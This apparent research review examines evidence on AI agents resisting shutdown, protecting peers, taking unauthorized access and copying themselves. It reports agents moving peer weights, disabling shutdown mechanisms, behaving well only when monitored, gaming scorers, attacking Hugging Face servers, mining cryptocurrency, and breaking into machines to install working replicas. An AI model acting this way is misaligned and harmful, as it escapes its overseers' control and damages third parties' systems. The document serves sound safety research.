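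All eight models protected their peers in some way, at rates of up to 99 percent. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro moved a peer's weights in up to 97 percent of trials. In one trial, it copied the file and gave the copy a new date so that the copy would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, arguing that the shutdown was unethical. A peer's presence also affected how agents treated their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31 percent of trials on average with a peer present and 1 percent without one.

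*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on LessWrong, tested five of the models on parts of the study. It confirmed that agents usually do more for peers they have worked well with, but it did not confirm how much more. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, while Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged setup, and their results also differed from the published ones, so the model behind the API may have changed.

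The replication then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Agents protected the person about as much as the AI, so loyalty among AI systems is an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests a broader reluctance to harm a colleague. But a person has no weights to move, so the comparison doesn't explain why agents moved weights.

Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models protected peers more than larger ones, though the decline with size was uneven. This is the opposite of what would be expected if greater capability led to more of this behaviour. Training may also change the form of the behaviour more than its amount. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, the rate of moving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while the rate of behaving well only under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5 percent. The total for all the behaviours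 hardly changed.

Some agents in these experiments moved weights without being told to, which is relevant to self-copying. But an agent that saves another agent's weights is not gathering resources for its own goal. The experiments are better evidence that agents can acquire unintended aims than that they make copies as a means to whatever aim they have.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rate of unwanted behaviour in these experiments ranges from zero to 100 percent, partly because the studies test different models and count different acts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, for example, counted shortcuts whether or not the agent hid them, while other studies count only covert behaviour. Four features of the tests can also raise or lower the rates.

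In *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals that conflict with their instructions. They placed agents in realistic scenarios with opportunities to preserve themselves, acquire resources or protect their goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that rates of scheming were low but rose sharply when the prompt included phrases that encouraged the agent to act on its own initiative.

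Kahn describes Google DeepMind research from the same month, which may be the same study. In it, scheming for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing once the prompt no longer stressed how important the agent's goal was. Businesses hardly ever include that kind of emphasis in their prompts.

Pressure doesn't always have this effect. In *Instrumental Choices*, raising the stakes of the job made no difference, possibly because warning an agent that an outage would be serious is a weaker push than telling it to put its goal first. This kind of pressure also doesn't explain peer preservation, because Dawn Song, who led that research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the agent's task or goals.

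**Role-play.** Language models learn from a lot of fiction, including stories about AI systems that resist shutdown. When a test resembles such a story, a model may continue the plot as it would in any other story. Potter and colleagues set their scenarios at an invented company called OpenBrain, the name of the AI company in *AI 2027*, and they list role-play among several possible explanations for their results. Scenarios based on ordinary office work reduce this problem because few stories are about tasks like transferring a budget.

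An agent that moves weights because the situation resembles a story has still moved them, so role-play would not make the behaviour harmless. But role-play would make how often an agent does this in a dramatic test a poor guide to what it does in ordinary work.

Unclear instructions can account for some of the misbehaviour in these experiments, but not all of it. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reported that agents often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while solving simple maths problems. A follow-up analysis by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) attributed much of this to instructions that didn't make clear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. In *Instrumental Choices*, making the rules vague raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 14. But in the peer-preservation replication, another AI model classified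 the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, and judged that in 99 percent of them Kimi noticed that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a reason for going ahead.

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates how often it misbehaves. It may also misbehave because it guesses that the researchers want it to. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched their transcripts for signs that a model suspected a test and found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote, "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test", and followed the rules. In another, it suspected a test and took the shortcut anyway. The search could not detect suspicions that a model never wrote down, and some companies encrypt their models' reasoning.

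An agent can sometimes tell from its environment that it is being tested. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of scheming tests, uses GPT-4o to make up the result of each command from a description of the tool, instead of running the tool. This keeps conditions alike for every model, but an agent might notice inconsistencies that a real computer would not produce. Zhang and colleagues avoided that problem by running their agents on a real cluster.

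### Results that would favour each side

Low rates alone can't settle the disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each. If the runs were independent and each had the same chance of a shortcut, the true rate for either model could still be as high as about 1.8 percent. At that rate, a company running a million such jobs a day would see about 18,000 shortcuts a day. That would matter little if each were a small budget transfer, but a great deal if even one created a copy that could keep copying itself.

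Experiments would support instrumental convergence if the same agents sought extra chips or copies while pursuing many unrelated goals, and did so only when these were useful. The evidence would be stronger if the agents took more than the task required, despite a clear rule against it and without pressure in the prompt. No experiment has yet combined these conditions, and existing ones provide only part of this evidence. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents' use of shortcuts depended on how useful the shortcuts were, and some of Zhang and colleagues' agents made too many copies.

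Critics such as Thorstad and Gallow would gain support if agents in such a test stopped once they had enough, or asked for permission, even when taking more would have helped and nobody was likely to notice. The record of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives their view some support. It would be stronger evidence if it held in longer tasks and in more capable models, since the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short and had no lasting consequences.

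The selection argument doesn't require agents to want copies of themselves, so it also applies to an agent that makes too many by mistake. Its supporters would need to show that overreaching agents are used more afterwards, for instance because their owners see more finished jobs.

Researchers could test the first two positions together by adding the comparison from *Instrumental Choices* to Zhang and colleagues' cluster. Agents would have a range of jobs, a clear limit on replicas and an official method that worked. Extra copies would speed up only some of the jobs. If agents exceeded the limit only where copies helped, and did so in most of those jobs, they would be treating copies as a means to many different ends. If they exceeded it equally often whether or not copies helped, error or habit would be the better explanation.

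## Incidents in which agents took access or computing power they were not given

In 2025 and 2026, AI developers found several cases of their agents taking unauthorized access or computing power during training and testing that was not designed to study such behavior. These incidents lack the comparisons that make an experiment informative, but they involved real systems, and some of the agents worked for days with far more freedom than the office jobs in *Instrumental Choices* allowed.

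### Mining on training chips

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the training of ROME, an agent for programming and other long computer tasks. The team used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. ROME practised in sandboxes (computing environments isolated from other systems), and automatic tests checked its work.

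During training, the team's servers set off a burst of security alerts about attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. The team concluded that ROME had used training chips for mining and opened a connection to an outside computer. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) quotes the team's statement that the events "were not triggered by prompts requesting tunneling or mining".

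The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured network. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the times with their training records. The traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The logs also recorded ROME making the calls that led to the traffic, so an outside intruder is unlikely.

ROME's purpose is much less clear. A programming task that ends with an automatic test doesn't obviously give ROME a use for money, so this may not be an example of instrumental convergence, even though money is useful for almost any goal. The team described the behaviour as a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. ROME had also learned from about a million public code repositories, some of which probably contain mining software, so it may have reproduced something it saw in training.

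The only report of the incident comes from ROME's developers, and outside researchers do not appear to have checked the logs. It would help to know which task ROME was doing, how much cryptocurrency it mined and who owned the account that received the proceeds. If the account belonged to a stranger, ROME might have downloaded a program with a hidden miner. The developers reported diverted computing power but no copy of ROME on other hardware.

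### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Much more is known about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on it, and three outside researchers from METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

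OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

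Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. However, they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores many AI datasets, to look for records of earlier test runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

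Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
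| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60 percent of cases and finding solutions or records in about 30 percent. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt could reveal both a solution and how it was scored. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications carefully. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for most of their analysis, and often found that it adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

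The agents gathered resources, mostly access rights but also some storage and computing power. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored files in a stranger's account with another company and ran programs on a machine someone else was renting.

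Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues read fits that account, but the agents didn't necessarily think they had permission. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset. Such objections rarely stopped the agents. One wrote "task impossible, peers doing it" to justify continuing.

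### How well the agents worked together

The incident is also a rare example of a very large team of agents working without human direction. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Others invented personal mailboxes, rules for reserving shared equipment, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation.

The work still suffered from the problems seen in much smaller teams. The coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", agents overwrote one another's files, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a long time. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period they studied, and the researchers could not determine how much of the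 coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Some agents took risks that could help the group but could only harm their own chances. For example, several deliberately brought down their own target programs to test whether a modified version would replace them. One agent promised to run such an experiment, tried to postpone it by two hours, and went ahead after another agent argued that the result would "save hundreds".

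An agent that cared only about its own task would normally keep its target and its remaining time. Some of these agents believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose, but others helped even though they had something to lose. A learned habit of cooperating explains this more simply than Bostrom's point that an agent may not mind the loss of one running version. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to channels that the agents improvised. Bostrom's point explains the help only if the agents shared a goal, but each had its own task to pass.

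### What outlasted the agents

OpenAI's researchers had launched the 1,200 agents, among tens of thousands of instances. The agents found one another, and so gained hundreds of helpers without starting any new instances. According to OpenAI, they took passwords, data and source code from Hugging Face, but not the weights of any OpenAI model. The programs they ran on Hugging Face's servers carried out commands and returned results, while the model that chose the commands remained with OpenAI.

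The agents did pass on their roles. The agent that started the main message board met another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent called the first "my predecessor" and became the coordinator. Zhao and Zhao describe this kind of succession, but it was easier here than in their tests because another instance was already running and needed only the notes.

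After agents stopped, later ones could still use the information they had left. Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack, probably because an outside process ended them. A later group found the board and adopted the earlier group's digital signatures. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to the software store.

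OpenAI had already wiped an earlier board when it replaced the store on July 6, but agents built a new one within two days of the tests restarting. OpenAI notes that the research model had trained during a period when such boards existed. The practice of building boards could therefore have survived both in the notes that agents left and in the weights that training had changed. This gives the selection argument a real example of behaviour that spreads without any agent copying itself, although the behaviour lasted only weeks and OpenAI controlled which models ran.

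### Cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar behaviour. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, and later a fourth. In each, Claude models reached the internet from another company's test environment and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems.

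Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of about one in 35,000. This rate is a poor estimate of the models' tendency to behave this way, because many of the tests may have had no way to leave the test environment, and a scan can miss cases. The agents obtained access rights, as OpenAI's agents did.

The UK AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, the models tried to trick people into adding malware to an open-source software project. If the attempts had succeeded, the malware could have reached the computers of people uninvolved in the test.

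Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reports that agents changed the model they ran on, which the security company Irregular calls "agentic self-modification". In Zhao and Zhao's tests, people had made the switch. An agent that switches to a larger model gains computing power at its owner's expense, while one that switches to a cheaper model may be saving its owner money. Switching models doesn't by itself create a second working agent.

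### A means to the task or a habit from training

This behaviour has two main explanations. Agents may have sought access because it would help with their task, as instrumental convergence predicts. Or training may have rewarded similar behaviour so often that it became a habit, which agents followed whether or not it helped.

The Hugging Face records contain good evidence that usefulness mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents mostly turned to the board when the official method failed, much as they did in *Instrumental Choices*. The coordinator also seemed to give up on Hugging Face after other agents found no link between the company's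 systems and their target programs, but the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

OpenAI's training records support the second explanation. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent took over its machine to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

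These examples also support the first explanation. The agents were copying a library and editing a post, and in May others had tried to fill in a spreadsheet and find a protein file. They had different tasks, but all of them sought access they had not been given, as instrumental convergence predicts. The tasks were short assignments, though, rather than lasting final goals.

The two explanations are therefore hard to separate. Access is useful for many tasks, so agents that seek it earn more reward, and training strengthens that tendency. After enough training, an agent may seek access without working out each time what it is for. Wijk and colleagues found signs of this. Agents often joined the attack with no clear idea how it would help, hoping to find something interesting. A mixture of the two explanations fits the evidence better than either alone.

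The tendency also depended heavily on the agents' instructions. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they had the harness and system prompt that its customers use. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments, and it calls some of these results preliminary. If the figure holds up, it supports Thorstad's view that an agent can have a use for power and still not seek it, because the access would have been just as useful to the agents that had been told to stay within bounds.

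To learn how much training contributed, researchers would have to train a similar model without rewarding such probing and compare the two models. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover where the behaviour came from. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

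### Breaking in, breaking out and full escape

In October 2026, the AI researcher Sourbut distinguished between breaking in, breaking out and full escape. In the ordinary sense, an agent breaks in when it enters somebody else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of the environment its developer put it in. It escapes fully only if it can keep running somewhere its developer cannot switch it off.

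The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did the first two. ROME's connection to an outside computer was at least a partial breakout. But none of these developers has reported a full escape, which would require the agent to move its weights to hardware outside the developer's control or install another model there.

OpenAI's agents had some of what they would have needed to copy themselves, including internet access, stolen passwords, storage and other people's servers. They apparently lacked their own weights, and servers that process datasets don't usually have the chips to run a large model. They could have looked for better hardware and installed an open-weight model from Hugging Face's public collection, but neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe an agent doing so. The agents may have seen no use for a copy, since more than a thousand of them were already working together, or they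 may never have considered making one.

OpenAI could stop the agents because they still depended on its computers, but doing so took time. On July 20, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, and on July 23 it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models. It then found one more version still in use, which it shut down on July 29. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned that stopping this incident offers no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

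## Experiments on whether agents can copy themselves when told to

During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents stole passwords and took control of other people's servers, but they apparently did not steal their own weights, so the incident reveals little about whether they could have set up working copies. To measure that ability, researchers tell an agent to copy itself and see how far it gets. How much a success proves depends on how much help the agent had. In some experiments it was given a ready-to-use machine, and in others it had to break into one.

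### Copying to a machine the agent may use

Early agents did badly at such tasks. *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, a web page by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, summarizes findings from the organizations that tested them. In December 2023, METR found that agents built on GPT-4 could run commands and write code but got stuck in loops and made unrealistic plans. In April 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two of its first Gemini models could not complete any of the tasks it gave them.

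The Fudan group, by contrast, reported that agents built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, could copy themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models.

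Each agent received a short instruction to replicate itself and login details for a service that would start a new container (an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer). It had to work out which files it consisted of, transfer them, and start the inference server and the harness. The researchers had deliberately left some necessary software off the agent's list of requirements, so it also had to notice what was missing. An attempt succeeded if both programs ran in the new container and the copy answered a greeting. Models with more than 30 billion parameters had two hours, and smaller ones had 40 minutes.

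Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best two, Mistral Large with 123 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a test of general ability, tended to do better, and none with an average score below 39 succeeded.

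The work resembled ordinary system administration. In one successful attempt, Qwen2.5 72B started with a vague three-part plan. By step 15 it had worked out that it needed to start the server with "the correct script", and after two rounds of exploration it had identified that script. It finished in 32 steps. Some agents were less careful and killed other programs that got in their way.

Pan and colleagues made the task easy. Both containers ran on one physical server, the agent didn't have to pay for anything, and nobody tried to stop it. The copy only had to answer a greeting, which doesn't prove that it could make another copy. The 2024 paper reports chains of replicas, but the 2025 success rates are for single copies. In further tests, some agents succeeded despite missing software tools, a restricted network or too little disk space.

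### Testing the steps one at a time

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench (Black, Stickland and colleagues), which divides self-replication into 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. The five leading models tested completed many of the steps, but the researchers judged that none posed a credible threat of self-replication at the time.

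This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results. Their agents already had access to the weights and received a machine on request, so the experiment mostly tested the third area.

According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent in 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families when one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task. This standard is generous because an agent that solves a task in only 7 percent of attempts has about an even chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

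Air and colleagues cite the institute's finding that success on component tasks then rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Even at that rate, a whole replication would be unlikely to succeed on the first attempt. If it took four steps, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, an agent would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. A second try at each step would raise that to about 50 percent, but an agent can't always try again, for instance if its first attempt alerts the machine's owner.

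### Agents that had to break in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the security research group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence. An agent had to get into another machine through a weakness the researchers had planted, then install a model, an inference server and a harness. They counted a run as successful if the newly installed model answered requests.

Only the agents built on open-weight Qwen models moved their own weights, while the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well those agents can set up a model on a captured machine, but not whether they could obtain their own weights.

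| Model | Runs | Not refused | Full control of target | Weights moved | Working replica | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 36 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 85 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 47 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
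| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 31 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 25 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Claude and GPT found breaking in easier than copying themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in every run that it didn't refuse, but it produced a working replica in only six. Most of the improvement from Opus 4, released in May 2025, to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came from better success at moving the weights and getting the server to work. The exact replication rates are uncertain because there were so few runs, with 95 percent confidence intervals of about 65 to 90 percent for Opus 4.6 and about 20 to 50 percent for GPT-5.4. The gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is still far too large to be chance.

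Qwen3.6-27B had more trouble breaking in, but it moved its weights in 27 of the 28 runs in which it gained control. Its score equals GPT-5.4's, but it had a much smaller model to move. It also handed the copying to a second agent that started with an empty context (the text a model can take into account at one time), whereas GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session.

When the second agent failed, the usual reasons included running out of context and transfers that took too long. The larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B launched a second agent in only half of the runs in which it had gained control. Air and colleagues did not tune the harnesses or train any model for the task, so a determined person could probably get higher rates from the same models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since.

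Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, but it changes some results a lot. With refusals included, the success rate is 72 percent for Opus 4.6, 27 percent for Qwen3.6-27B and 15 percent for GPT-5.4. Refusals are weak protection against a person who wants the agent to succeed, because they were inconsistent and depended on how the instructions described the task, and anyone with an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

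### How far the targets were from real ones

The target machines had no firewall for their web applications, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated requests. Each had a single, simple weakness. Each also stored, in a place the agent could reach, a login that gave control of the whole machine. Air and colleagues say this is rare in real web applications. The agent knew the target's address, and the target had enough disk space and suitable chips.

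An agent on the open internet would have to find such a machine itself. Air and colleagues did not test this step, which they think is probably the main bottleneck, since few servers reachable from the internet have chips that can run a capable model. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 is therefore the chance of success once an agent has found a suitable and almost undefended machine.

Some agents found a simpler method than the researchers had planned. They noticed that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face instead of copying the weights from their own machine. Opus 4.6 did this most often. Blocking large transfers between the two machines would not stop an agent from getting the weights this way.

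Air and colleagues doubt that defenders would react in time. One replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that found companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. But that median covers intrusions of all kinds, many of them designed to go unnoticed. An agent that copies Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has to move about 119 GB and then occupy expensive chips, and the chips' owner may well notice. But companies that work with AI often move files of this size and run servers with such chips, so the activity may not look suspicious.

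### Copies that make further copies

The full definition of self-replication requires that the copy can also copy itself, so a single working replica doesn't satisfy it. Air and colleagues tested for this ability in two ways.

In the first experiment, the researchers saved the state of a machine on which an agent had installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, then started attacks on a new target from that saved state. These second-generation agents produced a working replica in 10 of 114 runs (9 percent). Agents started from one of those replicas succeeded in 6 of the 94 runs they didn't refuse (6 percent). These agents refused another 327 runs, which the researchers attribute to the name of the target.

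Copies could produce further copies, but the researchers continued the chain by choosing a successful replica and starting many new runs from it. If each generation had only one attempt, with success rates of 19, 9 and 6 percent, about one chain in a thousand would reach the third copy. Each generation faced a different kind of weakness, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean that copies get worse.

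The second test was a continuous chain on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first machine and did not intervene again. On each new machine, the agent installed its weights and harness, passed on the instruction and started the next agent. The chain made three hops in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. The last copy was working when the researchers ended the experiment.

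This is the clearest demonstration so far of an agent that meets the full definition. Anyone trying to stop the four copies would have had to deal with companies in four countries. But the researchers had set up every target and arranged for each machine to find the next one. One completed chain also isn't enough to estimate a success rate. If each hop had the 33 percent chance of succeeding that Qwen3.6-27B had in the main test, about one chain in 27 would make three hops without a failure.

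### The simulator's 13,000 copies

Palisade Research also built a public simulator of how such copies might spread. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that, with unlimited targets, the simulated Opus 4.6 produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours.

A short calculation gives about the same number. Suppose every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, which is within the measured range, and succeeds 81 percent of the time. The number of copies then grows 1.81-fold in each round, and twelve hours contain 16 rounds:

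1.81¹⁶ ≈ 13,000

Air and colleagues call the result an upper limit. It applies the success rate against weak machines with known addresses to every later attempt. The supply of targets is unlimited, so K is infinite in the growth equation for populations of copies. Users of the simulator can change the number of targets, the network speed, the duration and the success rate. The researchers mention no setting for copies that defenders remove, so the removal rate d is apparently zero.

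The number of copies also depends heavily on the success rate. Over the same 16 rounds, a 33 percent rate gives about 100 copies, 19 percent gives about 16, and 6 percent gives two or three.

The figure of 13,000 replicas is probably also too high because Opus 4.6 installed a less capable model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in the experiment. The agents on the captured machines would therefore run on Qwen, which succeeded 19 percent of the time. If Opus 4.6 kept making replicas at its own rate and the replicas succeeded at Qwen's, there would be about 65 replicas after twelve hours. The replicas could keep the higher rate by sending their requests to Opus 4.6 through Anthropic's servers, but Anthropic could then cut them all off at once. Reaching 13,000 would require an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 that copied its own weights to each machine.

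Experts told Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*) that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI system acting on its own. The experiment supports ranking the risks this way, since the agents were following instructions, as a criminal's agent would. It provides no evidence that they would copy themselves without being told to.

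### Copies that borrow a model from another machine

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026) suggests a way around the shortage of machines with suitable chips. It describes a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, run by an AI agent whose language model was small enough for a single chip. The researchers released the agent from one machine into an isolated virtual network and tested whether it could find each target's weakness, gain administrator access, and start an independent replica there.

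The network included servers, workstations and simple connected devices. CleverHans Lab, which ran the study, explains on its page about it that copies on weak machines sent their requests to captured machines with better chips. Many machines therefore needed to hold only the harness. This greatly increases the number of machines an agent could use, but makes the copies depend on the fewer machines that run the model. If defenders found and disconnected those machines, the other copies could no longer decide what to do.

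Individual attempts to break in often failed, but the worm still spread because many copies could keep trying a difficult target until one succeeded. For example, an agent with a 19 percent chance of success per attempt has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, provided that the attempts are independent and that a failure doesn't lead anyone to fix the weakness or remove the agent.

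### What a review of the evidence concluded

In 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", its weakest label. The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of its authors judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and used realistic enough conditions.

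For replication, the reviewers assessed only two studies, the 2025 paper by Pan and colleagues and RepliBench. They marked both as reasonable for measuring the right thing and gave both a caution on the other two points. But they counted the Pan paper as evidence for the ability and RepliBench as evidence against it, and under their rules such a conflict produces the rating "speculative". As the reviewers acknowledge, the rating reflects a disagreement between two studies that tested different parts of the job. With more generous scoring, the rating would have been "weakly plausible".

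The review does not cover Palisade's result. Its search for studies ended in August 2025, nine months before Air and colleagues published the experiment. If the reviewers had given it the same marks as Pan and colleagues' paper, two of three studies would have supported the claim that agents can copy themselves, and the overall rating might have risen to "weakly plausible".

One of the review's criticisms would still apply. It finds that neither study showed sustained replication against a realistic series of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, avoiding detection and obtaining more computing power. Air and colleagues' agents did acquire machines, but the researchers had made those machines easy to capture, and nobody was looking for intruders. The review adds that fully realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to run responsibly. A researcher can't release a self-copying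 agent on the internet to see whether it survives, so a lack of realistic evidence doesn't mean agents lack the ability.

### Replication in developers' safety frameworks

While models' measured ability to replicate rose, two leading developers gave replication a smaller role in their rules for which safeguards a model needs. Air and colleagues trace these changes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed autonomous replication as a reason to apply the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, one of its stricter levels. Version 2.0 (2024) made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0 (2026) removed it from the capability thresholds for that level.

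OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally listed self-replication with minimal human instruction among its critical risks. The second version, from 2025, moved self-replication from the tracked categories to the research categories. OpenAI still studies the ability, but a model no longer has to meet special conditions before release just because it can replicate itself.

Air and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that a developer could justify such a change by separately testing the abilities that replication depends on, such as hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both gained control of the target in nearly every run they didn't refuse, so a hacking test on these machines would have found almost no difference between them. Yet the share of runs that ended with a working replica rose from 16 percent for Opus 4.5 to 81 percent for Opus 4.6.

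## How memory, network bandwidth and shared hardware limit copies

Each of the 13,000 copies in Palisade Research's simulator ran on its own machine. Copies that share a chip or a network link compete for it, so a new copy can slow down the ones already running. The slowdown may be negligible or severe, depending on whether the copies are answering requests, moving files or training a model together.

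### Many instances on one chip

A language model's weights sit in the chip's memory, and the processor has to read them again for every token, because its own fast storage is far too small to hold them. The A100, on which Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, reads about 2,000 GB a second. The model's weights take up 54 GB, so

reading time per token = 54 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 0.027 seconds

One instance can therefore write at most about 37 tokens a second.

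The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 54 billion operations. An A100 can do about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it finishes the arithmetic for one token in less than 0.2 milliseconds and spends over 99 percent of the time waiting for data from memory.

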